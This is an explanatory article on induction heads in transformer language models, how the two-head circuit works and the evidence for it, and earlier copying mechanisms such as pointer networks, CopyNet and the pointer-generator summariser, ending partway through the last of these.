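# Induction heads and earlier work on copying, pointers and attention heads in NLP

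## Background: attention, copying and the question of what was new

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. When the current word has already appeared in the text, the head finds the word that came next and makes the model more likely to predict it again. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic named it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found such heads in toy transformers with two layers. Less than three months later, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made the much larger claims that these heads may account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt and that they form abruptly, early in training.

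The idea of copying from recent text is much older than induction heads. Speech-recognition researchers built it into a language model in 1990, and in the mid-2010s several groups designed neural networks that copy a word by pointing to it. How much of the induction head was new therefore depends on which part of it is meant.

### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, a step that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, justify by the chain rule of probability. For the three-token text "the cat sat", with the bar read as "given", the product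 is

$$P(\text{the})\times P(\text{cat}\mid\text{the})\times P(\text{sat}\mid\text{the cat})$$

To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

Training adjusts the network's weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. The measure of success is the loss, which for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and for a text is the average over its tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat (with base-2 logarithms it is the bit, about 0.69 nats). A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats, one given 1/10 has a loss of 2.30, and one given 1/100 has a loss of 4.61. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over them would have a loss of about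 10.8 nats. Because the scale is logarithmic, a difference in nats corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. A loss that is 0.4 nats lower means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, averaged geometrically.

Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than early ones, partly for reasons that don't depend on the model. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes this in terms of entropy, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. As the number of preceding tokens grows, the entropy of the next token can only stay level or fall, because the longer context contains everything in the shorter one.

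A longer context gives a language model more repetition to use. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, have appeared earlier in their context of about 4,000 tokens. This figure probably overstates how much copying helps, because it counts every recurring token, presumably including commas and words like "the" that a model can often predict from grammar alone. Still, a model can gain a lot by reusing earlier text.

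### Attention

Inside a transformer, every token position carries a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. Attention moves information between positions. One unit of it, an attention head, multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions open to it, turns the matches into weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, where the transformer first appeared, give the computation in one line:

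$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing as d_k increases. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this scaling, large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and learning slows down.

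For example, suppose a head with d_k = 4 has the query (1, 1, 1, 1) at the third position of a text, and the keys at the three positions are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products with the query are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5), the output is about (7.1, 2.9), a blend of the three values in which the first dominates.

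If the first key matches much better, so that its dot product is 20 instead of 4, its weight rises to 0.9998 and the output is almost exactly (10, 0). With a sharp enough match, the average becomes a lookup of a single position, which makes attention usable for copying. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and values determine what information is moved. Elhage and colleagues treat these as two separable computations, and their analysis of induction heads relies on that separation.

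A transformer runs many attention heads side by side. The original had eight in each attention layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 model family, whose smallest version has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Heads acquire their roles through training and nobody assigns them, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each head does.

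### Four families of network

The precedents for induction heads come from four families of neural networks, which differ in what text they can use and what they predict.

A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary of them, called the hidden state, which it updates with each new token. Anything the network will reuse later has to be stored in that state. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, a standard recurrent design, on the same data and context length as their transformers. The LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens early in the context but did worse on later ones. Much of the work on memories, caches and pointers in the 2010s got around this limitation by letting recurrent networks access earlier items directly.

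In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder turns an input, such as a German sentence or a news article, into a sequence of vectors. The decoder then writes an output, such as an English translation or a summary, one token at a time. Attention began in this setting. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of research on the insides of language models, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace it to recurrent translation models. The first transformer was also an encoder-decoder, but without recurrence. Encoder-decoder models usually copy from one text to another, such as from an article to its summary, whereas an induction head copies within a single text.

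Masked language models fill in blanks. To train BERT, the best known of them, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens in each sequence at random, replaced most of those with a mask symbol, and had the network recover the originals from the words on both sides. Without masking, the network could read the answer from its input. Many early studies of what individual attention heads do examined BERT, but it is an awkward comparison for induction heads because a model that fills gaps has no "next token" in the sense that an induction head needs.

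Decoder-only transformers have no encoder and use a single stack of layers to process the text and predict the next token at every position. Before the softmax, each attention layer sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity. This makes their weights zero, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. GPT-3 and the models in both Anthropic papers are decoder-only. Such a model can copy from anything in the context so far, including its own output.

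### What an induction head does

When a token A that was earlier followed by a token B appears again ([A][B] … [A]), an induction head puts much of its attention on the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", this favours "sat", and after "sat" it favours "on", so the head can continue a long repetition one token at a time. This works for arbitrary tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested their heads on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right tokens. Induction can also make predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Potter" does, and Olsson and colleagues found that a model got worse at predicting that "Potter" during the part of training when induction heads formed. In a standard transformer, an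 induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, and one-layer models do not develop induction heads.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

The larger claims about induction heads concern in-context learning, a phrase with two meanings that are easy to confuse.

For Brown and colleagues, in-context learning meant picking up a task from the prompt. A few-shot prompt typically contains 10 to 100 worked examples, followed by a new case for the model to complete, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers usually measure how well the model does on the task. On the TriviaQA trivia benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from the examples or merely recognises a task it met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also explains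 the term through demonstrations in the prompt.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss at each position in the context and found that it falls roughly as a power law over 1,024 tokens. Olsson and colleagues adopted this broader sense of in-context learning and reduced it to one number: how much lower the average loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They write the subtraction in both orders, but a bigger drop always means more in-context learning. Early in training, their models show a drop of less than 0.15 nats. After the abrupt change, the drop is about 0.4 nats, so the correct token at position 500 gets about 1.5 times the probability of the correct token at position 50. They chose this measure because it does not depend on a selection of tasks, but they acknowledge that it does not isolate any specific behaviour.

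The two measures need not move together, and in the published results they don't seem to. The drop in loss of about 0.4 nats is nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters, whereas few-shot performance in the GPT-3 family rises strongly with size. Olsson and colleagues' partial explanation is that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens or so, before the measurement starts, and then improve about as much as small models do, but from a lower loss. Showing that loss falls along the text is not enough to show that a model learns tasks from examples.

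### Three questions about novelty

"Were induction heads new?" bundles together questions that can have different answers:

1. Was the behaviour known? Plenty of earlier models copied recent words. Fewer looked up what had followed the current word last time, and only that is the induction head's rule.
2. Was the circuit known? This asks about the arrangement inside the network, in which one head prepares the information that a later head uses for matching.
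3. Were the claims about in-context learning and training known? They go well beyond the existence of the heads, so it also matters whether they hold up.

Building a copying mechanism into a network is different from finding one that the network has learned. If adding a pointer lowers the loss, that shows copying helps, but it leaves open whether a network without the pointer would learn an equivalent mechanism and what that mechanism would look like. Elhage and colleagues say their work differs from earlier studies of attention heads mainly in its goal, which is to give an end-to-end mechanistic account rather than an empirical description of attention patterns. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the work on induction heads moved from single heads to interactions between pairs, but they also criticize the research community around it for often rediscovering older findings.

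The main works, in order of date:

- 1990: Roland Kuhn and Renato De Mori added a cache of recently used words to a language model for speech recognition.
- 2014: Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues brought attention into recurrent translation models, and Neural Turing Machines coupled a network to a memory that it could address by content.
- 2015: Pointer networks produced their output by selecting positions in the input, while end-to-end memory networks applied attention repeatedly to stored items.
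- 2016: CopyNet and a model by Çağlar Gülçehre and colleagues combined copying with ordinary generation; the pointer sentinel mixture and the continuous cache applied related ideas to language modelling.
- 2017: The pointer-generator network used a learned gate to choose between copying and generating in summaries, and Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer.
- 2018: Devlin and colleagues released BERT.
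- 2019: Studies led by Kevin Clark, Elena Voita, Phu Mon Htut and Olga Kovaleva examined what individual attention heads do.
- 2020: Kaplan and colleagues charted loss by position in the context, and Brown and colleagues made few-shot prompting famous with GPT-3.
- 2021: Elhage and colleagues described induction heads.
- 2022: Olsson and colleagues tied them to in-context learning and to an abrupt change in training.
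- 2023: *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, by Angelica Chen and colleagues, reported the abrupt appearance of syntactic attention in BERT.
- 2026: Godey and Artzi gave transformers an explicit copying module again, years after pointers had largely fallen out of favour.

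## How an induction head works

In the example text "Zor Blick met Ann. Zor", each word and the full stop counts as one token. If no training text contains this name, a model can infer that "Blick" follows "Zor" only from the start of the example. An induction head uses this earlier occurrence with the help of another attention head in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues worked out this two-head circuit from the weights of a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that a standard transformer also contains.

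### The two heads, step by step

Every position has one vector, and each head adds its output to that vector without erasing what was there. This running sum is the residual stream. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained it had 768 dimensions, of which a single head worked with only 64, so a head can put information in a part of the vector that the token's own representation hardly uses. The circuit needs this spare room:

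1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Blick" attends to the position just before it and copies the identity of "Zor" into a spare part of Blick's vector. That vector now records both that this token is "Blick" and that "Zor" came before it. The head does the same at every other position.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Zor" computes a query from the current token. In effect, the query describes a position whose preceding token was "Zor".
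3. The induction head computes its keys from the part of each vector that the previous-token head wrote. Only the key at "Blick" matches the query, so nearly all the attention goes there.
4. The value comes from Blick's own representation. The head carries it to the last position, where it raises the logit of "Blick", the score that the final softmax turns into a probability.

Suppose the rest of the model gives "Blick" a probability of 1 in 10,000. Raising its logit by 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, which brings the probability to about 1.5%. Raising it by 10 brings the probability to about 69%.

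The head attends to "Blick" because the token before it is "Zor". The identity of "Blick" matters only after the head has attended to it. The attention pattern alone shows "Zor" attending to "Blick", but not that the match depends on a head one layer down. Earlier studies had reported previous-token heads, but not this use for them.

### The idealised rule

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, put the behaviour into a formula. Write x_j for the token at position j, represented as a vector, and t for the current position. Then

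$$\alpha_{t\to j}=\frac{\exp\left(x_t^{\top}W\,x_{j-1}\right)}{\sum_{k=2}^{t-1}\exp\left(x_t^{\top}W\,x_{k-1}\right)},\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{j=2}^{t-1}\alpha_{t\to j}\,x_j$$

The matrix W measures how well two tokens match. Attention from t to j grows with the match between x_t and x_(j−1), the token before j, and the output then raises the logit of x_j. In the simplest case the score is some number β when the two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. For the final "Zor" this gives:

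| Token at j | Token before it | Score | Attention if β = 2 | Attention if β = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blick | Zor | β | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| met | Blick | 0 | 0.10 | under 0.001 |
| Ann | met | 0 | 0.10 | under 0.001 |
| . | Ann | 0 | 0.10 | under 0.001 |

If "Zor" had appeared twice before, once followed by "Blick" and once by "Quill", the rule would split attention evenly between the two. Some other formal definitions count only the most recent occurrence.

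When the current token is new, the rule has no earlier match to attend to. Softmax weights must still sum to one, so the rule spreads attention over irrelevant tokens. The heads that Elhage and colleagues studied instead attend to a special token at the start of the text. Its value vector is small, so the heads move almost no information. Elhage and colleagues therefore plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, which shows how much information a head moves.

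*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can also match contexts by degree, which gives it something like the smoothing in classical n-gram models. Those models predict a word from counts of short word sequences, and smoothing lets them make reasonable predictions for sequences that weren't in their training data.

### QK circuits, OV circuits and K-composition

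Elhage and colleagues split each head into two parts. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines how attending to a token affects the logits. For a head in the first layer, each circuit is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table is the score for attending from one token to another, and an entry in the OV table is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but it is a product of much smaller matrices.

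A head in the second layer works on vectors to which the first layer has already added something. Let E be the matrix that turns a token into its vector, and M the matrix by which the previous-token head transforms what it copies. After the first layer, and ignoring all other heads, the vector at position j is Ex_j + MEx_(j−1). The induction head scores a pair of positions by putting its own matrix W_QK between their two vectors, and the product expands into four terms:

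$$\underbrace{(Ex_t)^{\top}W_{QK}Ex_j}_{\text{no composition}}+\underbrace{(Ex_t)^{\top}W_{QK}MEx_{j-1}}_{\text{K-composition}}+\underbrace{(MEx_{t-1})^{\top}W_{QK}Ex_j}_{\text{Q-composition}}+\underbrace{(MEx_{t-1})^{\top}W_{QK}MEx_{j-1}}_{\text{both}}$$

The K-composition term compares the current token with the token before j, as the idealised rule requires. It is called K-composition because an earlier head's output helps build the keys, whereas in Q-composition that output helps build the query. In the basic circuit, the W of the idealised rule is therefore the product EᵀW_QK ME, to which both heads contribute.

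Heads can also combine through V-composition, in which a later head takes an earlier head's output as its value and passes it on. Elhage and colleagues measured its importance by freezing all attention patterns and removing the paths that run through two heads in a row. Removing these paths had little effect on the loss, so they left V-composition out of their account of the two-layer model.

### Why one layer is not enough

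In an ordinary one-layer transformer, the key at "Blick" depends on "Blick" and perhaps on its position. Nothing in it records the "Zor" before it, so the query at the final "Zor" has nothing to match. (An architecture that blends each key with the one before it removes the obstacle.)

In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads had OV circuits that mostly copied, but their QK circuits directed attention to tokens that could plausibly come next, based on the training data. This helps with common phrases but not with Zor Blick. The closest thing to induction they found in one layer comes from a quirk of how text is split into tokens. A name like "Ralph" can be one token when it follows a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't. A head at "R" can then attend to the whole name earlier in the text and predict "alph".

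*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves this limitation formally. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. For a one-layer transformer to do this on inputs of length n, the product of the number of heads, the dimension and the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to n.

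In the proof, Alice has k bits and Bob wants the i-th, but only Alice may send a message and she doesn't know i. To be sure that Bob gets the right bit, she has to send at least k bits. The two then form a sequence from Alice's bits, in which Bob places a question mark before the i-th bit, a zero before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. A transformer that solves the induction task will output the i-th bit at the end of this sequence. But in a single layer, the keys and values at Alice's positions don't depend on Bob's symbols, so Alice can summarise her side of each head as one weighted average and one normalising sum. If the transformer were small, this would be a message of far fewer than k bits, which contradicts the minimum.

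Two layers need only a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension, and precision that grows with the logarithm of n. Wang and colleagues showed that one head per layer, without MLP layers, is enough to approximate the idealised rule, with an error bound that doesn't depend on the length of the text. In their construction, the first layer uses only position and the second uses only content.

The lower bound describes how model size must grow with context length, and it probably doesn't explain why actual one-layer models fail. Twelve heads of 64 dimensions at 16 bits give a product of about 12,000, several times the 2,048-token context of the Anthropic toy models. The better explanation is that the key lacks the needed information and that any workaround is hard to find by training.

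### Evidence from the weights

Elhage and colleagues looked for heads that work together by multiplying the matrices of each first-layer head with those of each second-layer head and comparing the size of the product with the size of its factors. A large ratio means the later head reads from the part of the residual stream where the earlier one writes. Their diagram showed only one strong kind of link, K-composition between a single first-layer head and some second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were induction heads.

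The researchers also used eigenvalues to test what the heads do with the information, since a strong link doesn't show this. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies it. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a mix of tokens that raises its own logits when the head attends to it, which is a form of copying. In the K-composition term, positive eigenvalues indicate that the score is high when the two tokens are the same. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The researchers plotted all the heads by how positive their eigenvalues were in each of the two cases, and the induction heads clustered in the corner where both measures were highest.

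The researchers considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition. They answer that strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues, and that it implies nothing about the OV circuit. That deals with the selection worry, but they acknowledge that the test is still imperfect. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so one of its two tokens would lower its own logit.

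Chris Olah, who led the project, later added a correction to the diagram, beside a summary of follow-up research dated February 2023. Because of a bug in the team's software, the diagram had measured something narrower than composition in general, which happened to pick up the induction circuit strongly and filter out most other links. In the corrected version, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This lets them match more than one token back.

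### A second algorithm

A different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds a vector marking each token's position to the residual stream. In the example, an earlier head at the final "Zor" attends to the first "Zor" and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one to that position to form its query, so it attends to position 2, where "Blick" is. This is Q-composition, and it needs no previous-token head. Researchers call this mechanism pointer arithmetic, after the programming practice of computing with memory addresses.

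The models in the two Anthropic papers cannot do this, because they use position information only to compute queries and keys and never put it in the residual stream. The same is true of models with rotary position encoding, a popular alternative.

Masked diffusion language models generate text by filling in blanks, and a blank has no current token from which to build the query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that a first-layer head brings the neighbouring token into the blank to build the query and also builds the key at the answer, so the circuit uses both Q- and K-composition.

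### Two definitions

The 2021 paper never pinned down what counts as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues concede that they had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together and had named the heads in it. For the 2022 paper they needed a definition that would work in large models with MLP layers, whose weights they could not read in the same way, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. An induction head is one that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

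- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" scores each head on prefix matching and copying. The prefix-matching test gives the model 25 random tokens repeated four times and averages the head's attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The copying test also uses 25 random tokens and measures how much of the head's total increase in logits goes to the attended token, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Using random tokens rules out heads that only attend to plausible next words. The scores form a continuum, so the cutoff for calling a head an induction head is a matter of choice.

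Since a change in September 2022, the published wording has described prefix matching as attending to tokens that "were followed by" the current token. Read literally, this means whatever came before the first "Zor", which doesn't fit the circuit. The next sentence correctly describes the target as the token that induction would predict next.

The 2021 account describes the mechanism of an induction head, while the 2022 definition covers only its behaviour. A head that uses pointer arithmetic can pass the behavioural test without having the two-head circuit. A head that passes can also do something else on ordinary text, because the test uses random tokens, which leave it little to do except repeat. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps with translation and scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. In small attention-only models, the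 behavioural scores correlate well with the eigenvalue measures, which is the main reason to think that the two definitions apply to the same heads there.

The behavioural test is also easy to apply to other models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, used it to find likely induction heads in publicly available models, including the largest GPT-2. He reported the results in a comment published with the 2022 paper.

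### How closely trained heads follow the circuit

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also commented there. Redwood had trained its own two-layer attention-only models and found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. To test the description, the group replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised pattern and measured how much this reduced the increase in loss caused by removing the head. A reduction of 100% would mean the idealised pattern worked as well as the head's own.

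Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of what its attention contributes. Making the induction head attend to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens (after "Zor Blick met … Zor Blick", the head attends to "met") recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

Redwood later ran a stricter test, which it described in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. This time the model had eight heads per layer, two of them induction heads. For every connection that the textbook circuit leaves out, the researchers fed in activations from an unrelated text. If the circuit were the whole story, the loss would stay the same. They measured it only after tokens where induction tends to help. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received only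 the unrelated text. The percentages below are shares of that gap of 0.053:

| What the induction heads could use | Queries | Keys | Values | All at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook circuit only | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of all first-layer heads at the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
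| Same, with three first-layer heads treated as attending only to the current token when building queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The 35% is not directly comparable to the earlier 65% because the two tests differ. The replication changed only which tokens a head attended to. Causal scrubbing also restricted the information the head used to compute its queries, keys and values.

The largest shortfall was in the queries. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token, or to other copies of it, and so alter its representation in a predictable way. The induction head's weights are adapted to this altered version, but the textbook circuit supplies the unaltered one. Most of the remaining shortfall arose because the head matches on more than one token. The test therefore supports the idealised rule better than it supports the wiring diagram, though the rule needs a longer match.

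The evidence is thinner for larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models with about a billion parameters or more, then tested the models on synthetic induction problems. In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 4.40%. K-composition predicts this difference, but the model solved very few of the problems even with all its heads. In OLMo 1B, accuracy started at only 1%. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.30%.

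## Copying a token from the input: pointer networks, CopyNet and pointer-generator models

An induction head finds a position and copies the token there. Designers of encoder-decoder models built copying into their networks because the models could otherwise only write words from a fixed list. An invented name like "Blick" would not be on the list, so a model summarising a story about Zor Blick would write UNK, a placeholder for any unknown word, even though the name was in its input. From 2015 on, several groups got around this by letting a network point to a position in the input and output the word there.

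Most of these models learn during training which position to point to. CopyNet (2016) has a component for continuing from the last word it wrote, which is close to the induction head's rule.

### Attention weights as the output

The first pointer model, introduced in *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015), was designed for geometric problems rather than language. The answers to these problems are lists of items from the input. One problem was finding the convex hull, which means listing in order the corners of the smallest convex polygon that encloses a given set of points in a plane. Each input point is a candidate at each step, so the number of candidates changes with the size of the input. An ordinary output layer has a fixed number of options, so each input size would need its own network.

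In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder's state acts as the query, and ordinary attention uses the resulting weights to blend the encoder states. A pointer network computes the same weights and treats them as the answer. Write e_j for the encoder state at position j, d_i for the decoder state at step i, and C_i for the position the network picks at that step. Then

$$u^i_j=v^{\top}\tanh(W_1e_j+W_2d_i),\qquad P(C_i=j\mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1})=\frac{\exp(u^i_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(u^i_k)}$$

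where v, W₁ and W₂ are learned. The softmax has one entry per input item, so the set of possible outputs grows with the input. The decoder receives the item it has just picked as its next input. Vinyals and colleagues generated a million training examples with known solutions and trained the network to give the correct positions a high probability.

Before designing pointer networks, the researchers added ordinary attention to a recurrent model of the convex hull problem. When they inspected the trained model's attention weights, they saw that the weights already pointed at the correct answer in the input. This gave them the idea for the new design, which uses the attention weights as the output.

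On sets of 50 points, the recurrent model found exactly the right polygon 1.9% of the time without attention and 38.9% with it, while the pointer network did so 72.6% of the time. A single pointer network trained on sets of 5 to 50 points also worked to some extent on larger sets. It found the right polygon 50.3% of the time at 100 points and 1.3% at 500, where its polygons still covered 99.2% of the correct area. The pointer network did less well on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. After training on 5 to 20 cities, it produced trips averaging 3.88 in length for 20 cities, against an optimum of 3.83. For 50 cities, its trips averaged 7.66, while those from a conventional approximation algorithm averaged 5.79.

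Given the input "Zor Blick met Ann.", a pointer network can output "Blick" by putting most of its weight on position 2, even if no vocabulary contains the name. An induction head can likewise copy a token regardless of which token it is. A pointer network can only output words from the input, and its formula doesn't make it pick position 2 after position 1, so it has to learn that from the training data.

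### A switch between pointing and generating

Translations and summaries need both copied words and new ones. Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Pointing the Unknown Words*, gave their model two softmax layers, one over a shortlist of common words and one over the positions in the source text. A small additional network, the switch, looks at the decoder state and the attended source context and outputs a probability d_t of using the shortlist. If w_t is the distribution over the shortlist and l_t the distribution over positions, the model's output is the two lists joined end to end:

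$$f_t=\left[\,d_t\,w_t\;;\;(1-d_t)\,l_t\,\right]$$

The model picks the largest entry in the joined list. Suppose the switch gives the shortlist a probability of 0.3, the best shortlist word has probability 0.4, and the location softmax gives the position of "Blick" a probability of 0.8. The shortlist word scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the position of "Blick" scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the model copies "Blick".

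The switch was trained on explicit labels. In the English-to-French experiments, if the correct French word was missing from the shortlist, a script searched the English sentence for the same word and then, using a dictionary, for an English equivalent. If it found either, that word's position became the target for copying. The training data therefore specified both when to copy and where to copy from. An earlier translation system by Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues also pointed into the source sentence, but only within a fixed range of relative positions, such as seven words either way.

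Pointing raised the translation model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 20.19 to 23.76, though some of this gain may be due to the dictionary. The gains in summarising news were much smaller. ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, rose only from 34.87 to 35.19. Researchers usually score summaries with ROUGE-1 and two related measures, ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L, which uses the longest common subsequence.

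One explanation is that the model had few chances to learn pointing, since the training data contained 2.7 pointers per 100 examples. But a second version of the data, with numbered placeholders for names, had 161 pointers per 100 examples, and ROUGE-1 still rose by only 0.22. Gulcehre and colleagues suspected that the placeholders had already solved most of the problem with rare names. Their clearest result comes from the artificial task of picking out the rarest word in a sequence of seven. Pointers for the 60 rarest words in the vocabulary cut the error rate from 48.2% to 17.4%.

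### CopyNet and its shared normaliser

In the same month, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, presented CopyNet, which needs neither a switch nor labels for it. Every vocabulary word v gets a generation score ψ_g(v), every source position j gets a copying score ψ_c(j), and one softmax covers them all. If x_j is the source word at position j, the probability of writing the word y is

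$$P(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\Big(e^{\psi_g(y)}+\sum_{j:\,x_j=y}e^{\psi_c(j)}\Big),\qquad Z=\sum_{v}e^{\psi_g(v)}+\sum_{j}e^{\psi_c(j)}$$

The first term is zero if y is a source word outside the vocabulary, and the second is zero if y is not in the source. The score for copying the word at source position j is ψ_c(j) = tanh(h_jᵀW_c)s_t, where h_j is the encoder state at that position, s_t is the decoder state and W_c is a learned matrix.

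For example, suppose the exponentials of all the generation scores sum to 10. Suppose also that "Blick" has a copying score of 3 and the other four source tokens in "Zor Blick met Ann." have scores of 0. Then Z is 10 + 20.1 + 4 = 34.1, and the probability of copying "Blick" is 20.1/34.1 = 0.59. The total probability is 0.71 for copying and 0.29 for generating. This split comes from normalizing all the scores together, not from a separate component.

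Training CopyNet minimizes the usual negative log-likelihood of the target sequence. When the correct next word appears in the source, raising its copying score lowers this loss, so the network learns when to copy without examples labelled for copying.

Gu and colleagues first tested CopyNet on artificial rewriting rules. A rule might replace the fixed symbols around a variable x and keep x itself, where x stands for 1 to 15 random symbols. A prediction counted as correct only if the whole output matched. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

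| What the rule requires | Encoder-decoder | With attention | CopyNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete x | 100 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Copy x once | 3.3 | 69.4 | 93.7 |
| Copy x twice | 1.5 | 22.3 | 98.3 |
| Copy x and drop y | 2.9 | 40.7 | 68.2 |
| Copy both x and y | 0.0 | 2.6 | 77.5 |

Ordinary attention can do much of what the simplest copying rule requires. Durrett explains in *Seq2seq II*, a set of University of Texas lecture slides, that a recurrent decoder can learn to count and then attend to the first source word, the second, and so on. This position-based addressing doesn't require comparing words.

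On short Chinese news items, CopyNet reached a ROUGE-1 of 35.0, compared with 26.8 for an attention model that also worked with whole words. In a dialogue test with names and other phrases that had not appeared in training, CopyNet produced the expected reply 50.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for the attention model.

### The pointer-generator summariser

See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, returned to an explicit gate but let the network learn when to use it. Their pointer-generator model summarises news articles in several sentences. It computes an ordinary distribution over the vocabulary, P_vocab, and reuses its attention weights a_i as the copying distribution. The copy gate p_gen mixes the two:

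$$P(w)=(1-p_{\text{gen}})\,A(w)+p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w),\qquad A(w)=\sum_{i:\,w_i=w}a_i$$

The model computes the gate by applying a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the attended source context, the decoder state and the embedding of the last word, which gives a value between 0 and 1. If a word occurs several times in the source, the formula adds up the attention on all its occurrences. See and colleagues summed the attention this way because they had noticed the model often attended to several occurrences of the word it was copying.

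Suppose the source is "Zor Blick met Ann.", p_gen is 0.2 and the attention on "Blick" is 0.9. The vocabulary doesn't contain "Blick", so its probability comes only from copying and is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If "met" has a vocabulary probability of 0.1 and attention of 0.05, generation and copying both contribute, and its probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06.

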